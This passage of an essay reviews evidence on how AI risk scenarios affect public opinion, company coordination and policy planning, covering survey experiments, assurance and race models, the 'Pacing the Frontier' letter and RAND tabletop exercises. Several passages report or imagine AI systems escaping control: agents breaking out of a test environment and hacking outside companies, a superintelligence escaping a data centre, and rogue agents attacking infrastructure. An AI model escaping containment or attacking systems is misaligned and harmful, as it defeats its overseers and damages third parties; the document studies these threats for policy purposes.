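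This is weak evidence that stories work better. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant, and each text had only 25 readers. Wilson asked people how much their concern had changed, but did not measure it beforehand or include a group that read something unrelated. The form offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which may have encouraged people to report an increase. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

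Critics of existential warnings fear instead that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

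The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise of 0.31 was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The only hint that the existential headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had seen them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

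Hoes and Gilardi write about concern, but these ratings are closer to perceived probability and severity than to worry. Their capability question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a problem. They came to suspect that it mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions in the second experiment. Their results are evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of concern to divide between dangers. But governments have limited budgets and staff, and according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, the experiments leave open whether existential warnings affect funding and regulatory attention.

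A story may help people notice more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types (worse health, loss of a service and violations of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which increases as answers are divided more evenly among more types. Entropy was 2.33 bits in the control group, 2.93 among people who only read a story and 3.70 among people who also discussed one, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types.

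The number of harms someone can name differs from all four outcomes defined above, because a person may think of political harms from a medical AI without considering them likely or worrying about them. The larger gain from discussion suggests that reading a scenario alone might widen people's thinking less than talking about it with others.

### Support for policies

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date creates more demand for action, as a scenario writer might expect. In their experiment with 2,440 American adults, three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each group saw a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group received no date.

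UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that nearer dates did not generally increase concern about job losses or support for limits on automation, job retraining or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not change. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang report that, of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about losing jobs. They suggest that people may have found it more credible than an imminent disruption.

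The 2026 date was about two years away for these participants, as the crisis in *AI 2027* was for its first readers. The result is a warning to writers who count on a near date to make people act. But most of *AI 2027* is an attempt to make its date believable, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants read only a short passage. The experiment did not measure how credible people found the forecasts, and it concerned jobs rather than a loss of control over AI. Readers who have seen two more years of progress may also react differently to a claim about the near future.

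Stories about a reader's own life may have more effect than dates. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model helps people write such stories. Participants give some details about themselves, the system proposes how an event might begin for them, and they continue the story while the model suggests the next few words. The researchers tested the system on science funding, with 1,007 people, and on satellite cybersecurity, with 894, but not on AI risk.

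In the science experiment, participants spent roughly six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. In the satellite experiment, they wrote about a cyberattack that disrupted their daily lives. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same policy issue. Another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the issue felt to each person's life and how much they supported action on it. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

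| Issue | Comparison group | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Read an expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made satellites and science funding feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people's views on science funding were already more settled. News outlets had covered science funding about 30 times as much over the previous two years, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to it, compared with 0.7% for satellites. Participants who knew little about science funding became more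 supportive, while the effect on the others was close to zero.

It is unclear which issue AI risk resembles more. AI receives heavy news coverage, which may have settled many people's opinions. But Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, so those opinions may not yet follow party lines.

Participants' comments suggest that a scenario can fail because readers find it implausible or because it distracts them from the policy behind it. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the science story working and for it failing, since some found such a delay implausible. One participant in the satellite experiment called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other people became so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. *AI 2027* has less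 of the second problem because it is mostly about governments and companies, but this also means it does little to show readers what the events would mean for their own lives.

The experiments also cannot show which part of the system mattered, because the personal details, the opening scene and the act of writing were tested together. A published scenario could include a personal opening, but its readers would not normally write the rest.

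### Votes and political priority

Survey participants give up nothing by supporting a policy or agreeing that an issue is important. Kestin and Soares found that before the Harvard talk, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that preventing AI from causing human extinction should be a global priority, alongside other dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People can agree with this statement without putting AI above any other issue, so they can still vote entirely on the economy.

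Among these studies, the satellite experiment came closest to measuring votes. Participants answered questions about whether they would vote against a candidate or ballot measure that cut satellite cybersecurity funding, and whether they would oppose a politician who proposed such cuts. The personal story raised these intentions by 0.41 SD compared with the expert-written story, and by 0.56 SD compared with unrelated writing. Because the questions presented the issue on its own, the results cannot show whether someone would reject a candidate over it after considering that candidate's policies on tax and healthcare.

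In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked which warnings about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

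Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk does not engage the public. They argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many people because they tend to underestimate how fast exponential growth accumulates. Their survey neither tested that explanation nor used the scenario. It ranked short messages against each other without a control group, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them would have moved people to act. The researchers also want to mobilise the public through everyday concerns, and one of them works at CFG, which publishes its own AI scenarios.

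Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political pressure. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Menon and Zhang's participants similarly became more concerned about unemployment without wanting the government to do more about it.

### Measurements after a delay

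None of these researchers measured any of the four outcomes again days or months later. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at the end of the event, and the others collected answers in the same session as the message. The 1982 cable television experiment used a more demanding test, counting actual subscriptions at least two weeks later. Scenario writers need effects that last at least that long, since a bill can take months to reach a vote and an election may be years away.

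A newer trial uses video, but it is about economics. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology replaces workers, how it makes them more productive, or an unrelated topic. They intended to measure attitudes to AI regulation and whether people signed up for training. Their registry entry, last updated on 18 June 2026, contains no results.

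An experiment on the *AI 2027* videos would need a large sample if the lasting effect is small. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD) requires about 15.7/d² people per group. An effect of 0.35 SD, similar to the average effect of stories on beliefs, would require about 130 people per group. An effect of 0.10 SD would require about 1,570 per group, all of whom would have to answer the follow-up survey.

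## How shared knowledge of incentives could change what companies and governments do

Survey experiments measure each person's beliefs separately, but whether a frontier AI company's leaders slow down depends largely on what they expect their rivals to do. A document that many people read at once might change these expectations, even if it taught them nothing new about AI.

### Knowing what others know

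Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, always meet at the same café. One morning each hears from a different neighbour that it has closed and that a new one has opened across the square. The news is now mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it but may not know that the others do. Ana might still walk to the old café, since she has no reason to think Ben has heard. If she sends him a message and gets no reply, Ben may know that she knows, but she can't be sure he read it. If a neighbour had told them both at the same table, each would have seen the other listening. The news would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

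The philosopher David Lewis used the idea of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) to explain customs such as driving on one side of the road. Drivers keep to their side because they expect others to do so, and expect others to expect the same of them. The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He also proved that if two people start from the same assumptions, and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Few people start from the same assumptions about AI, so a company and its critics can each know exactly what the other believes and still disagree.

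In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe applied the idea to ceremonies and advertising. People who see an advertisement during the Super Bowl all know that millions of others are watching. That knowledge is especially useful for selling products that people want only if others buy them too, such as a new type of computer.

Private briefings don't create shared knowledge. An adviser who briefs ten officials separately may convince all ten, but none learns anything about the other nine. If all ten have read the same scenario and heard colleagues and journalists discuss it, each can assume that the others know the story. *AI 2027* had this kind of publicity. In the introduction to her interview with Kokotajlo, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun described the scenario as writing so viral that it became an event in itself. But publicity only makes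 it common knowledge that people have read the scenario. An official may still not know whether colleagues found it convincing, and one who wrongly thinks they all dismissed it will stay quiet.

The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of silence in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term preference falsification for misstating one's wishes because of social pressure. Hidden opinions can make a group's behaviour change suddenly. Suppose five employees would all like their company to slow down. The first will say so regardless, the second will speak once one other person has, the third after two others, the fourth after three, and the fifth after four. All five end up speaking. If the second employee waits for two others instead, only the first speaks, and an observer concludes that hardly anybody is worried, even though all five still want the company to slow down.

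Employees of Google and OpenAI stated this reasoning in an open letter about limits on military AI. They accused the American government of trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that a rival would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

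### A game between two companies

A small game with invented numbers shows when this kind of knowledge can change a decision. Each number is what a company gets, counting both profit and safety, if it makes the choice on the left and its rival makes the choice at the top.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause. But a company that pauses while its rival races gets nothing, so its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the rival pausing. Pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3.

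This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Two companies that each see a 50% chance of the rival pausing will both race and get 2, although both would rather pause and get 4. More evidence that AI is dangerous might not help them, because they lack confidence in each other. Even common knowledge of the payoffs would not be enough, since racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. They would also need a reason to expect each other to stop, such as a joint announcement with a date.

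The problem gets harder with more companies. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, and the pause fails for everyone if even one of them races. The chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds the company needs.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than the 4p from pausing for every possible value of p, so racing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to pause. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

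In this version, shared knowledge cannot produce a voluntary pause. It can only help by building support for enforcement, because both companies can see that they would gain if someone punished racing. A penalty of 1.5 would reduce the payoff from racing to 3.5 if the rival pauses and 0.5 if the rival races, so pausing would be better whenever p is above 1/2. With a penalty above 2, pausing would be better whatever the rival did.

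Companies may not know which of these games they are playing. Suppose a company would gain only 3 from racing alone but thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival would gain 5. A rival that would gain 5 always races, so the chance of the rival pausing is at most 60%, and the company races too. Learning that the rival would also gain only 3 would make a voluntary pause possible, while learning that it would gain 5 would rule one out.

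### Discounting what companies say

Writers can use a scenario to work out how companies' incentives will change as events unfold. Kokotajlo did this and concluded that once one company pulled ahead, the companies behind it would start demanding safety rules.

A reader who knows this in advance can judge how much to infer from such a demand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be sincerely worried or purely selfish. If the company is behind, and both kinds of leaders would be 80% likely to call for rules, the reader learns nothing from the call. If the rules would make the company lose its lead, sincere leaders might still call for them 60% of the time and selfish ones only 10%. The call would then raise the chance that the leaders are sincere from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

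The kind of rule a company wants also matters. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would keep them in their present order, which suits the leader, while a ceiling on capabilities would let the others catch up. Readers can discount a company's support for a rule too heavily, though, since a rule that helps a company may still be a good one, and legislators can use the support of people who back it for selfish reasons.

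One of the clearest calls for restraint in 2026 came from a company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace that September. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting him, or the industry, control the pace. Amodei's call doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who was describing the moment when one company pulls away from the rest and never claimed that leaders would keep quiet. But it does mean that a company's call for rules is not a reliable sign that it is behind.

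### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary.

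The next day the list had 1,224 names, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that endorsed the statement. An early count reproduced there, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, gave these shares:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both their companies endorsed it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was absent. The percentages are weak evidence about the views of employees who did not sign, because some may never have considered signing, and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

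Before the letter, a researcher at OpenAI could only guess how many people at Google wanted a way to slow down. Afterwards, anyone could look at the list of signatories and assume that executives and officials had seen it too. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, was glad to find a consensus across the labs. For an OpenAI signatory who posts as viemccoy, the letter was the first thing to give hope of coordination. An assurance game requires this kind of change in what people believe about one another. Kokotajlo also became more optimistic that the world would choose a careful path, though partly because of other evidence from the previous two months.

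Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on launch day as *Pacing the Frontier*. Kuran's work suggests one reason, since an anonymous signature adds to the count without exposing the signer to pressure.

The signatories did not reveal whether their companies would pause if rivals did, which is what distinguishes an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. A company that pauses alone loses in both games, so pressure not to slow down unilaterally is consistent with either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, no company will pause just because it has learned that its rivals' employees are worried, and the request for government help is the most useful part of the letter. If the companies are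 in an assurance game, a reliable way to check on one another might be enough to get them to pause.

People can also agree on a text but interpret it differently. Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, objected that "emerging risks" could make readers think of today's security breaches while signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter. The letter made it common knowledge that the signatories wanted the same tools, but nobody can tell from the list how many of them fear extinction.

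### What the executives pledged

Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He estimated that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

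Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and report whether it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He expected the evaluators to make these agreements easier, because each company could verify what the others were doing. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

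Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Musk also backed Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

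It was now public that the heads of four rival developers favoured pacing in some form. But the specific pledge that Anthropic and OpenAI shared was about inspection. Inspection would let evaluators confirm that a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but neither company had made that promise or committed to a particular rate of progress. Musk's version requires even less, because companies could delay their releases while continuing to race internally.

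Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This reaction was predictable to anyone who knew that Amodei had argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Chinese officials therefore had reason to discount his warning, even if it was sincere.

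OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, Axios reported. OpenAI did not pause because its rivals had agreed to do the same. In the two-company game, an accident like this makes racing less attractive whatever the rival does, so a company may pause without any assurance that its rival will too.

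*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them. As of early December, no frontier companies appear to have announced an agreement to slow their research.

Amodei's follow-up also describes how information about incentives can change a rival's behaviour. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, because they see that it affects whom they can hire. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that applicants may praise the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. This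 would also be preference falsification, but people would be exaggerating a concern instead of hiding it. The method is also better suited to practices that hurt a company less than losing good applicants would, and a pause would usually hurt far more.

### Checking for real restraint

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said on 30 September that the executives "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He proposed a test to distinguish real restraint from an attempt to look responsible or to shape regulation in a company's favour. If Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back, their progress towards automated AI research would fall below trend.

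No company can pass this test just by making a statement, but the test is harder to apply than it sounds. Anthropic disclosed in June that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its internal code. That share has to level off as it nears 100%, even if nobody slows down development. A technical obstacle could also slow the trend without any company choosing restraint. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so if they adopted Musk's kind of pacing, the public trend might flatten while the internal one kept rising.

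Evaluators could more easily check inputs, such as computing power. Kokotajlo cites estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggests that cutting this share to, for example, 10% would slow their race considerably. The effect would weaken as the companies' total computing power grew, since 10% of a total that has increased fivefold is as much as 50% of the original. A limit on the absolute amount used for research and development would avoid this problem.

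Both versions of the test depend on access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had not let METR investigate other incidents. Permanent evaluators would be a large improvement if they could see how a company uses its computers and were free to publish what they find.

### Whether coordination is easier than people suppose

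Katja Grace of AI Impacts had questioned the idea of an unstoppable race before any of these statements. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), published in April, she asks what prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to a mutual pause, when all four say that AI poses a huge risk. They are powerful and rich, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. If they decided together to stop, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they need and work out how to verify the agreement. She also asks what prevents them from reaching an agreement with China's leader, whom they could contact and who presumably wants things they can offer.

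The events of September supported part of her argument. Soon after Amodei published his essay, the other three said they supported pacing, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge without a treaty or a threat of punishment. Getting rival executives to take compatible public positions turned out to be fairly easy.

Turning those positions into slower research is harder. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and will need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Trump, whose administration could help remove that obstacle, rejected the slowdown. The financial stakes are also very large, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI.

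Grace's question is useful because people who call coordination impossible have to name the obstacle to answer it, and some of the obstacles look manageable. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. This would partly avoid the need for many parties to pause at once.

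If the four executives could arrange a pause as easily as she suggests, their failure to do so may mean that some of them gain more from racing than they admit, as in the version of the game where racing alone is worth 5. If so, outsiders should put less effort into helping them talk to one another and more into enforcement.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Public knowledge can also do harm if rivals learn from it how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity is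 how much teams mind losing to a rival, and the model assumes it is the same for every team in a race. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams. It compares the risk when each team knows only its own capability with the risk when both capabilities are public. Abandoning safety adds at most one point to a team's score, so a higher μ means that skill matters more relative to skipping safety.

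| Enmity | μ | Disaster risk, private capabilities | Disaster risk, public capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

Public knowledge makes the race safer only in the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less. When capabilities are private, a team takes risks if its own capability is low, and it usually wins only if its rival is weak too. When they are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are closely matched, so public capabilities become more dangerous than private ones. In all four rows, teams that did not even know their own capability would take full precautions.

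In this model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption in a model of two countries racing for a powerful military technology. They added a number m, called decisiveness, for how reliably a lead leads to victory. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, then:

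probability that country 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

A lead in capability is more decisive when m is higher. With a lead of 0.5, country 1 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 10. If enmity and decisiveness are both high, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge, as in the earlier model. At lower decisiveness, public knowledge is safer, because countries that see a wide gap between them compete less, and closely matched ones gain less from cutting corners when luck plays a larger part. In one calculation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge at an m of 6. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, the race is more dangerous whatever the countries know.

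Secrecy can do harm, as it did in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness also did harm when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to catch up.

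Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe two calmer cases. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the other case, South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme did not start a race with its rivals. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, and South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built nuclear weapons anyway.

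Public knowledge of AI capabilities could raise or lower the risk, depending on which rivals learn about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues say decisiveness is likely to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers expect rapid progress, which describes frontier AI fairly well. Alberto sees Anthropic and OpenAI as well ahead of other developers. If those two are also close to each other, publishing their exact capabilities could make both less careful. He thinks China is too far behind to threaten the Western lead. If he is right, openness between the US and China might reduce the pressure to race, but Axios reports that Chinese models are closing the gap.

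The competitors cannot sign an agreement in either model, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can destroy the trust an agreement needs. Their conclusion is about knowledge of capabilities, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" mostly revealed what employees want. Learning that a rival's staff would like to slow down gives a company no new reason to cut corners. If this knowledge makes the companies less hostile to each other, the 2013 model predicts less risk, whatever they know about capabilities.

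Kokotajlo's test is more awkward because anyone who can see the trend change can also see how close each company is to automating its research. Evaluators could avoid part of this problem by confirming that a company has cut the computing power it uses for AI research, without publishing how capable its best system is.

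## How scenarios are used to test plans and rehearse decisions

Rivals who trust one another enough to slow down still need a plan that works. Writing a scenario can help them develop one, even if it persuades nobody, because it requires whoever proposes a policy to work out what would happen after a government or company adopted it.

### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny takes its name from AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. An author takes a policy and a plausible starting point, then writes out what happens next, month by month if possible. Companies and governments in the story must act according to their interests. If the policy stops working, or depends on somebody acting against their own interests for no apparent reason, the author changes the policy and writes the story again.

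A scenario can test whether retraining, which seems sensible because workers displaced by earlier automation moved into new kinds of jobs, would still help if AI could do all knowledge work. In an invented example, ten million office workers lose their jobs, and the government offers each of them a nine-month course in a manual trade or care work. When they finish, there are only three million vacancies, so seven million people are still unemployed. Meanwhile, the AI systems that replaced them have been doing robotics research. If capable robots arrive in month 24, the people who found manual jobs in month nine will have had 15 months of work before machines start competing for those jobs.

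Better courses would not fix this, because AI is also learning the work people are retraining for. The author might keep retraining only for jobs where customers want a human, and give everyone else an income. The original policy might be fine if AI can do only half of office work, or if robotics takes another 20 years. The exercise shows supporters of retraining that their policy depends on such assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

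The method also changed the AI Futures Project's own plans. While drafting *AI 2040*, its writers wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that outperformed the best programmers. They then realised that each country would need technology to check on the other, and that much of it did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and gave this technology a higher priority in the policies they recommend today. This is better evidence for the method than the retraining example, since the writers found a fault in a plan they liked. But a careful reviewer might have found the fault without a story.

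To find faults of this kind, the writers ask whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is doing what serves them best given what the others are doing. For instance, two countries that sign a treaty to stop racing will probably look for ways around it, which a summary of the treaty can easily leave out. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The method allows for this, but the writer must explain why someone ignores their own interests.

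Placing a policy in a scenario can show that it would do little about the main problem even if it were enacted. The AI Futures Project imagines that Congress has made AI developers legally liable for the harm they cause, then applies this law to the crisis in *AI 2027*, where the company OpenBrain suspects that its best system is misaligned and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The prospect of a lawsuit does little to help OpenBrain decide whether to shut the system down. Liability could still reduce other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. The group suggests that supporters of a modest policy look for a story in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to contrive the plot.

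Passing the test shows only that the policy would work in one imaginable future. An author who wants a plan to succeed can also make the other characters cooperative, or skip over the difficult months. The AI Futures Project admits that writing a detailed scenario can make its authors too confident, and recommends using outside reviewers and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

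### Letting other people make the moves

In tabletop exercises, people who are trying to win make the decisions. The lie detector that made treaties easier to keep and then led to a coup came from one of the *AI 2027* games, as Kokotajlo described in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Each country's advisers wanted to know how to tell whether the other side was cheating. With the detector in use, anyone who broke the treaty would have had to hide it from their own chain of command.

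A treaty expert writing alone might have missed the president's loyalty tests, which made government at home less stable. Kokotajlo says his team had not been thinking about lie detectors until the game.

The discovery still depended on a quick judgement by the people running the game, who decided that such a device was "probably possible". If they had ruled it out, neither the treaty nor the coup would have happened in that form. Planners can use a game to find consequences that nobody had considered, but not to estimate how likely the technology is.

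The AI Futures Project also hoped to get other people's ideas through its scenario contest. In one entry, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope led to world government. Kokotajlo marked both down for plausibility. He also looks for scenarios that are internally consistent, cover politics and ordinary life as well as technology, and don't skip large parts of the timeline.

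His workshops are less demanding, with three hours for participants to write a scenario and an hour to read one another's. At one workshop, the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall in order from the fastest futures to the slowest. Two people who disagree about AI can compare their scenarios to find the date at which their expectations diverge. This seems a more realistic use of amateur scenarios than the contest, because people can learn where they disagree even if their scenarios are implausible.

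### Exercises with officials

Governments have started to take part in AI exercises too, many of them run by the American research organisation RAND. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can attend.

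*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. After a first round of decisions, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

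The players' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They wanted to mobilise forces near Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks. They also looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres. A government can prepare these without predicting which crisis will come.

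Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials, so the findings partly reflect the views of people who already studied AI policy.

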